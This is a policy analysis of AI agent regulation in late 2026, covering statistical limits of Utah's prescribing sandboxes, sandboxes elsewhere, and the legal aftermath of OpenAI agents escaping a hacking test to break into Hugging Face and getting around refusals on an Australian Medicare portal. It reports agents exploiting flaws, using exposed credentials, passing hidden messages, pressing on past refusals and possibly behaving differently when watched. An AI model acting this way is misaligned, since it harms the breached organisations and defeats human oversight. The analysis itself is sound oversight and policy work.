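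The relevant sample size is the number of cases in which the error could have happened. Nolla must miss no hard stops, but if only 10 of the first 100 patients were pregnant, too young or otherwise ineligible, a perfect record would still be compatible with missing up to 26% of such patients. The state could get a much more precise estimate by testing the app on several hundred invented patients who should be refused.

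Utah's revised rule for Doctronic deals with a similar problem. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. If those had been spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, each group would have had only 25, and even an error-free record would have left the upper bound on its error rate at about 11%. Now each group needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, which would lower that bound to 1.2% if there were no errors.

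All these figures depend on assumptions that may fail. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so errors may not be independent. If the AI misjudged acne on dark skin, for example, and few of the first 500 patients had dark skin, the overall result would hide a serious problem for that group. Also, if Nolla changed the model after patient 450, only the last 50 cases would have tested the new version, and its bound would be about 6%.

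The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only four in five, an error-free record over 500 patients supports a bound of 0.75% instead of 0.6%. Finally, it assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones. Fadul told KSL that the service might one day accept patients from the age of 13, and results from adults would not show whether it is safe for minors.

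### Rare events, other agents and behaviour under observation

Small trials often miss rare harms. If an AI causes a severe injury in one of every 10,000 cases, the chance that it will do so among the first 500 patients is only 5%. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 cases without an injury. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because their worst likely effects are mild, but for the same reason, success with them is weak evidence that the AI can handle riskier drugs safely.

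The monthly sampling adds evidence slowly. Suppose the AI makes 10 serious but unnoticed errors in 10,000 prescriptions. A random 10% sample would include one of them on average, with about a 35% chance of including none. Patients may report some errors, but someone who receives a useless cream may conclude that the treatment doesn't work. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The switch to sampling also comes just as the number of cases becomes large enough to reveal uncommon errors.

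Utah tests one company's product at a time, so it also learns little about how different companies' agents interact. In a few years, Nolla's AI might send its prescriptions to a pharmacy's agent, which might accept them because a physician's name is attached. An insurer's agent might then treat the pharmacy's acceptance as confirmation. An error could spread along this chain even if each agent had passed its own trial, as in IMDA's example of the invented stock figure. A sandbox could study this only if several companies joined the same trial.

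The 3/*n* rule also cannot help with a system that behaves differently when it is being watched, because the supervised cases are then not a fair sample of the unsupervised ones. Five hundred perfect prescriptions under observation would put no limit on the error rate afterwards. Nobody has suggested that Nolla's AI does this, and a narrow system that scores photographs is unlikely to. The problem is serious for trials of general agents, given the test-aware models that TC260 describes. Reviewing cases at random, without any signal the agent could detect, would reduce it.

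Even a well-run trial covers only the tasks that the regulator and the company agreed on. An acne trial would not show whether a model might break out of a test environment, as the agents that reached Hugging Face did in July 2026.

### Sandboxes in Europe, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027. The original deadline was August 2026, but the 2026 amendments extended it. As in Utah, the provider and the authority agree on a plan, the authority supervises the trial and can suspend it, and the provider remains liable for damage to other people.

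The legal relief is narrower than in Utah. The Act's requirements still apply, but a provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking them. At the end, the provider receives an exit report, which it can use as evidence that its product conforms to the Act. A recruitment agent could go through a sandbox before the high-risk rules start to apply, but it would have little time to do so in a country that only just meets the deadline for opening one.

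Spain began early and chose 12 AI systems for a pilot in 2025. The pilot mainly produced guides to complying with the Act. These should help companies that build agents, but they don't measure how often an autonomous agent fails.

China's plans are less definite. In Framework 3.0, TC260 recommends "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" sandboxes that allow room for mistakes with new technology and for correcting them, while authorities act promptly against dangers to the public or to national security. It also wants regulators to keep pace with the technology. Since the Framework is not binding, an authority would still have to set up the trials and decide which rules to relax. The proposal does not appear to have produced any results for autonomous agents yet.

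Singapore has no AI law to relax, so it offers companies help with testing. In July 2025, IMDA and its partner, the AI Verify Foundation, opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which connects companies that use AI with specialist testers and covers agents. GovTech's phased release of coding assistants looks more like Utah's approach, and it used agents for real work. But GovTech was trying out tools for its own use, without an outside regulator approving each stage. The release produced better controls that other organisations can copy, but it did not produce a failure rate they could rely on.

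The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority opened one of the first regulatory sandboxes for finance in 2016 and added live testing of AI in 2025. Firms try out a system on the market with advice from the regulator, whose rules still apply. The regulator said the first group's uses included debt advice and complaint handling, but no error rates were published for an agent acting alone.

The British medicines regulator runs a separate scheme for medical AI, called AI Airlock. Early products in the scheme included software that summarises radiology reports to support clinicians and doesn't treat patients by itself. In October 2025, the government proposed AI Growth Labs, where it could temporarily modify rules in several sectors. That would bring Britain closer to Utah's model.

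Utah is therefore the clearest case of a regulator testing whether an agent can do work that the law normally reserves for people. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) also describes Doctronic's system as an autonomous agent, but the autonomous part of the experiment has barely begun.

### Looser rules or better evidence

Critics of sandboxes have considerable evidence for their concerns. Companies apply to get relief from a rule, and the relief takes effect before anyone knows whether the product is safe. In Doctronic's case, the board that licenses doctors heard about the trial late, and the company's own staff did the first reviews. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after officials accept it and faces less scrutiny than at the start. Nolla hopes to eventually automate a much wider range of medical decisions.

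The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy. A waiver that long looks much more like deregulation than a trial. Utah's three-year limit gives a company a stronger reason to produce results that would persuade a legislature.

Defenders reply that regulators cannot learn how an AI prescribes on its own while the law forbids it to do so. This is true for the stages in which the AI acts first and a physician checks later, but it is less convincing for the first stage, in which physicians must approve every prescription. The AI is then only advising them, and a company could probably collect most of the same evidence under ordinary law. The argument for a waiver therefore rests mainly on what happens after patient 100, so the state should check those cases most carefully.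 Reviewing all of the next 400 is reasonable, but reducing the review to 10% after patient 500 is harder to justify, since the evidence at that point would still be consistent with a serious error in one case out of 170.

Not all regulatory relief produces evidence, either. Letting an AI send prescriptions generates data about its prescribing, but capping a company's penalties generates no data and gives the company less reason to be careful. A sandbox would be easier to defend if it offered only the exemptions its experiment needed.

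On the other hand, Utah has changed its pilots in response to what it learned. It removed drugs, tightened the rule for moving to the next stage and strengthened the requirements on health records. It has also begun to use independent evaluators, who will test whether products meet the state's standards, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. These changes made the pilots stricter, which counts against the view that sandboxes only loosen rules. However, Utah made some of them only in response to public criticism, which was possible because the state publishes its agreements.

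Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, would prefer a licensing system for medical AI, with common standards instead of contracts negotiated separately with each company. Sandbox trials are compatible with licensing because they could help regulators work out what a fair standard would be. Utah's figures on how often doctors disagree with each other would be a useful starting point.

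Sandboxes also miss many of the agents that cause trouble, because a company applies only if a rule would otherwise block its product. Tidying an inbox or managing a database requires no licence, so the makers of the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails, or of the agent that erased PocketOS's data, would have had no reason to ask for a trial. Regulators are therefore collecting evidence mainly on narrow agents in already strictly regulated professions, while general assistants with much wider permissions reach the public without a supervised trial.

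## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: who could act

Regulators may have even less power over an agent that is never released to the public. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Because the EU's AI Act mostly regulates products on the market, European officials and lawyers disagree about whether it applies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating under consumer protection law.

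### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. It had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers in order to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on them began to look for answers elsewhere. They exploited previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face and search for the solutions. This didn't help them cheat, since most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they had found a paper online describing a stricter grader.

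| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for others that were meant to work separately |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its internal systems |
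| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as the cause |

The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts or the software it distributes. OpenAI later added that they had run code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

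Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left the systems. OpenAI (2026) said in a late July update that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services run by other companies.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet against the rules, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know how significant that was. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with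 hindsight.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published their own report the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

Anthropic and Google have made similar disclosures. On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the test. The Gemini model seems to have misjudged which systems it was allowed to attack, which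 is a different fault from breaking out of an isolated environment, though the effect on the companies was probably much the same.

### Loss of control, cyber offence or failed containment

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the intrusion looks like loss of control. OpenAI had stopped directing the agents in any useful sense, which fits the broad definition in the EU's Code of Practice. But OpenAI could shut them down once it found them, and it had not tried to do so before 19 July because it did not know what they were doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which the intrusion would not count because OpenAI regained control within days.

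OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are possible with current models. With this wording, OpenAI does not quite call the intrusion itself a loss of control.

The event also resembles a cyber offence, because the agents carried out a sophisticated attack on a real company, but it lacks an attacker with a criminal purpose. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. One of his employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and perhaps outside its task, while others refused to take part because they classed it as unethical. Another hesitated until a fellow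 agent gave it the go-ahead. This suggests that the models could often recognise the limit, so their training looks more at fault than if they had simply misunderstood.

"Failure of containment" is the easiest label to support, because OpenAI has admitted most of the facts. The test environment was not properly isolated, the monitoring was off, and staff did not pass on the warning from May. The label places the fault in OpenAI's precautions and does not depend on what the agents intended.

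Each label leads to a different duty. If the problem is loss of control, the provider has to examine why its models behave this way and perhaps retrain them. If it is cyber offence, the main question is how dangerous the models' skills are and who should have access to them. A failure of containment calls for better isolation and monitoring. In Europe the AI Office does not need to pick one label, because providers must address both loss of control and cyber offence, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it shouldn't. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The behaviour therefore depended on both the model and its setup, and a regulator that tested only the public product might have missed it.

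The label can also affect whether a company must report an incident. Companies that signed the Code must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the matter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company could call a small breakout a containment fault and conclude it wasn't serious enough to report.

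OpenAI briefed the Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion before going public, which it did within a day of connecting its agents to the breach. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an earlier incident, in which models escaped testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, since nobody was hurt and the law's clause on deception would be hard to apply. The voluntary federal practices on control incidents came out three months after the intrusion.

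### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. On a plain reading, OpenAI's prototype did not count as a general-purpose model when it broke into Hugging Face.

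There are several arguments against this reading. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The agents did end up in the real world, but the phrase seems to be meant for trials that a company plans to run there, such as letting hospital staff try out a new system, whereas OpenAI planned to keep its test out of the real world.

The Act could also apply because of how OpenAI used the prototype. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo considers this the more persuasive argument for covering models that companies keep to themselves, because such models are of little use without tools and permissions. But he reads Article 2(8) as exempting work done before any deployment, including internal deployment. The case for applying the Act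 is therefore good if OpenAI's employees used the prototype for their ordinary work in the EU, but much weaker if OpenAI only trained and tested it. OpenAI's accounts describe training and testing, but they also mention cutting off research access to the model after the incident. The AI Office would need to know what that access was for.

The European Commission has suggested a broader view of internal use. Its *General FAQ* says that a model is on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service supplied to others, or that affect people's rights. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. This would make enforcement easier, but it is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8). If testing a model could by itself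 place it on the market, the exclusion would cover very little testing.

The Commission also relies on a model's lifecycle, telling Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If the provider eventually sells the model, the AI Office can then look back at how the provider trained and tested it. For a model that will never be sold, the argument is circular, because the duties cover the lifecycle only if the Act covers the model in the first place. The Commission's own guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, require documentation "for each model placed on the market".

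The Commission may have a better case over the second model. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears to have been public already, since OpenAI contrasts it with the "pre-release" prototype. If OpenAI was offering Sol in the EU, its tests of Sol did not come before market release, and the exclusion should not cover them. Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private Hugging Face data into a public dataset. But the prototype caused most of the damage, so a case about Sol alone would leave out the larger part of the intrusion.

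### When an agent escapes

By October the Commission had settled on a narrower position. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an official who told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

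Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He argues that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, that nobody who wrote it foresaw escapes of this kind, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service. The Act's wording supports his reading, because placing a model on the market normally means making it available to others, for example through a download or a cloud service, and OpenAI made nothing available to Hugging Face.

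The Act's purpose favours the Commission. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told MLex that the law cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The exclusion exists so that companies can do research without having every experiment regulated, and breaking into another company's servers has little to do with that aim. A court that gave weight to the Act's goal of preventing large-scale harm could reasonably agree with Uuk.

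Even if the Commission wins this argument, the Act would apply rather late. Isolation and monitoring could have prevented the intrusion only if OpenAI had put them in place before the agents escaped. If the Act becomes enforceable at the moment of escape, the AI Office could examine how a company responded and whether it reported the incident, but it would have trouble fining the company for poor precautions beforehand. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, by contrast, must follow containment rules before anything leaks.

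Two members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act draw different conclusions. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator, told Soares that the AI Office has sufficient powers but needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. The office can demand access to models, run its own evaluations, require safeguards and recall dangerous models. But Benifei describes the recall power as covering models on the EU market, and that condition is in dispute. Sergey Lagodinsky wants the Commission to clarify how it reads the testing exemption, and told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption is broad, he thinks the Act will need an update. He also argues that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when a company releases it.

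Lagodinsky has the stronger argument about the prototype. More staff would help the AI Office investigate, but would not settle whether it has the right to do so.

Sources also disagree about what the office could order. Scannell told MLex that it cannot restrict models from the European market and can at most impose fines. That seems to be wrong, because both Soares and the legal site Mondaq report that the office can restrict a model's availability. Restricting availability would have been useless in this case, however, because OpenAI had never offered the prototype to anyone and deactivated it after the incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says that a provider can always claim to have shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators consider measures to prevent the next incident, such as restricting internet access until the provider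 has dealt with the safety problems.

Pandit would also check whether companies are keeping the promises they made by signing the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Checking this may be the AI Office's most practical option, because it can ask what the companies have changed for the models they do sell. OpenAI has already paused some training, required monitoring for its more capable models, and told staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The AI Office could ask for evidence that these rules work.

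### What the AI Office has done

At the time of the intrusion, the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could only engage informally with providers until its enforcement powers began on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it information before then.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq, the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data, though news reports often link them to the hacking incidents. A separate set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

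In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient and sent them requests for information. It is unclear whether these requests were new or part of the August round. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies when she spoke about the requests on 14 October. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's advisory panel of scientists that one topic of the requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). The panel warned her that leading laboratories were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that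 many incidents might go unreported.

The AI Office's requests for information have legal force. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can lead to a fine. The office could therefore penalise an evasive company without first proving that its safety measures broke the law. The company might respond that the office had no right to ask about testing, since every request has to state its legal basis. Such a dispute could be the first to bring the testing exclusion before the EU's Court of Justice.

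The office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counted 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for active enforcement, advised the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible advice, and the security requests suggest the office is following it.

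The incidents have continued. In early September, MLex reported that OpenAI models had targeted a German website, which gives the Commission a case with a much clearer link to the EU than the Hugging Face intrusion. Bot Mutiny noted in October that there had been no finding against either company, and none appears to have followed by early December.

### The FTC, the police and the courts

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, whatever technology they use, so it doesn't have to decide whether a model was on the market. According to reports that Bot Mutiny summarises, it confirmed a probe of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies at the end of September, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency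 wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies also received demands to testify. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. So far, the FTC does not appear to have accused any company of breaking the law.

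Consumer protection law avoids the problem of testing, but its standard for unfairness may be hard to meet here. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Hugging Face is a business, and the known harm to its users is small. Deception might be easier to prove, for example if a company had advertised safeguards that it did not apply. But a deception claim would punish only the misleading promise, so a company that had promised nothing about containment might escape liability.

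Prosecutors and private plaintiffs could also act. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and The Record could not establish whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Laws against hacking generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are awkward to apply to a company whose agents acted without instructions. A non-profit has nevertheless sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the agents' breach violated California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

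Hugging Face would be the more natural plaintiff, but it is on friendly terms with OpenAI. The two companies investigated the intrusion together, and OpenAI has given Hugging Face access to a programme for cyber defenders. A victim with less to gain from cooperating with OpenAI might sue.

In Europe, such a victim might bring a claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. OpenAI could truthfully say this about its agents. Gori asks whether that should be enough, or whether the manufacturer should also have to show what it did to prevent the escape. OpenAI would find that much harder to show, given the warning in May and the monitoring it did not switch on.

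## The Medicare portal breach: Australia without an AI law

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026. Nobody noticed at the time, whereas Hugging Face detected its intruder before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI discovered the Australian breach in August, and the government learned of it in September. Australia had no law specifically for AI, and its older laws on hacking and privacy fit the case poorly. The government has since proposed an AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reports, but it does not plan to introduce a bill until 2027.

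### What the agent reached

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents showing that the agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia runs this portal, which researchers use to look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

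The agent ran commands on the portal, wrote files there, and retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the Medicare system itself was not compromised, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's agents had also visited the websites of the health institute, the Victorian health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. Marles first described these visits as "entirely normal", but OpenAI later said its agents had tried to get past the institute's access controls and had taken configuration data from the Victorian system that may not have been meant for the public.

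OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese stressed that the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the refusals. At a press conference in November, he called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

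### How the warning came so late

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's first message to the government. OpenAI did not know about the breach for about 54 of those days. It found the breach on 11 August, during the review of past training and testing that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion, and took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

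On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for public reports of security flaws. Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

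Albanese told Altman that the company had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was unacceptable. But the government shared some of the blame for the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed the breach.

The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that trusted the email would have had less reason to change its passwords. OpenAI apologised in the statement for both the access and its response.

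### Computer offences and the problem of intent

*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note by the law firm Sparke Helmore that predates the Medicare disclosure, identifies two offences in Australia's Criminal Code that look relevant here: unauthorised modification of data (section 477.2) and unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data (section 478.1). The agent wrote files and read non-public ones, so the physical elements of both offences may be present.

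As with the Hugging Face intrusion, it would be difficult to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access or modification. The agent carried on after receiving refusals, which would be strong evidence against a human hacker, but the agent is not a person and cannot stand trial. OpenAI staff had assigned it a question about public statistics, and nobody at the company appears to have known about the refusals until August.

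A prosecutor could point to the warning OpenAI missed in late May, when another agent reached the internet. That would help show carelessness, which is not the same as intending a break-in. Sparke Helmore adds that evidence in a cross-border case is hard to collect in time. Neither offence requires a developer to report what its agent has done.

No court has considered any of this. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent got the data "without breaking any current law", which goes further than the evidence. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Government sources thought a breach of the law was unlikely, according to an ABC report cited in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The federal police never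 opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. The government could presumably have made one, since the victim was a government agency.

### Privacy, infrastructure and consumer law

The Privacy Act protects personal information, and the agent does not seem to have obtained any, so the Act's duty to notify people of a serious data breach probably does not apply. The Act's duty to keep personal information secure applies to whoever holds it, which for Medicare is Services Australia.

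If the agent had copied patient records, OpenAI might have had to assess the breach and notify people. Patients could also have sued under a new right of action for serious invasions of privacy. Sparke Helmore expects that patients would struggle to get evidence of what the company did and whether it was reckless. To prove recklessness, a patient would have to show that people at OpenAI knew of the danger and disregarded it, and the records that could show this belong to OpenAI.

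Critical infrastructure law requires operators of certain assets to report cyber incidents and manage security risks, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* explains. Intent matters less here, because operators must report an attack whoever or whatever carried it out. But the duty falls on the operator that suffers the incident, so it is of little use if that operator has not noticed the incident. It is also unclear whether an old statistics portal would count as a critical asset.

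An advocacy submission, *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, asks the government to explicitly include AI systems among critical data storage assets. That could bring developers under the infrastructure rules, but a rule about attacks on a developer's systems would need extra wording to cover attacks launched from them. According to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*, the newer Cyber Security Act sets a 72-hour deadline only for reporting ransomware payments. That deadline would not apply to the portal breach, because the agent was seeking an answer to a question and demanded no ransom.

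Under consumer law, unlike criminal law, the agent's lack of human intent would not matter much, because a company can be liable for misleading customers without intending to. But the breach involved no consumer, since Services Australia did not buy the experimental model and OpenAI made it no promise about how the model would behave. The government is considering changes to consumer law for agents, but Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* mentions autonomous purchasing agents, which raise different issues from a break-in.

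OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell Australia about the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases and would welcome mandatory reporting, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

### The guidance on test environments

In its annual threat report in October, the Australian Signals Directorate named the unintended actions of AI agents and the testing of models as new threats (The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*). On 12 November the directorate published guidance on securing AI testing environments. This complements the joint guidance from May on agents in ordinary use.

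The new guidance is mainly for senior leaders, such as chief information security officers, who authorise tests of AI's cyber security capabilities. It concentrates on riskier tests, in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards to see the most it can do. The main danger it names is that an agent will misuse this access and get into systems outside the test.

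Before a test, an organisation should work out how the agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection. It should limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. Operators should rehearse an emergency shutdown and be able to isolate systems. The agency also asks organisations to monitor agents, keep humans overseeing them, plan for incidents and learn from each incident. Like Singapore's IMDA, it warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

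This advice closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents were taking a hacking test, but it fits the Medicare breach less well. The Medicare agent was answering a question about health spending, so a developer could conclude that the guidance did not cover such a run. The task also needed the live internet, so OpenAI could not have sealed the agent off completely. It would have needed limits on what the agent could do to the websites it visited, and monitoring that stopped it after repeated refusals.

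OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The guidance is only advice, so Australia could not have punished OpenAI merely for lacking such monitoring.

The Australian AI Safety Institute has also published a classification of risks from groups of agents. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* describes its three tiers: agents that one organisation governs, agents whose organisations share some governance, and agents that meet in open environments. The tiers depend on who can set rules for the agents, not on how much harm they could do. The Medicare agent resembled agents in the open tier because Services Australia had no agreement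 with its operator, although it interacted with a website rather than another agent.

### What the government has proposed

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach but did not publish the review's findings. The recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Their wording in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is more tentative than some headlines, which announced new criminal penalties and mandatory reporting.

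| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties" | Proposed; needs legislation |
| Independent evaluation of frontier models | Proposed as part of the same legislation |
| Mandatory incident reports with a deadline | Recommended for consideration; length of deadline not known |
| Some protection for companies that report incidents or near misses promptly | Officials are to explore options |
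| Offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Officials are to explore options |
| Stocktake of government systems that agents could exploit | Ordered; due by March 2027 |

According to a ministerial statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the rules would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. This would avoid much of the European dispute over models in testing, because the duty would apply before a model reaches the market. But an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere, even if the company running it does not wish to operate in Australia.

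A reporting deadline alone would still have left a long delay. Under the limit in New York's RAISE Act, 72 hours from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by about 14 August, eight weeks after the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery also has no effect on a company that never looks for incidents. The proposed duty to maintain security controls could therefore matter more than the deadline, if the regulator interprets that duty as requiring companies to monitor their agents during training.

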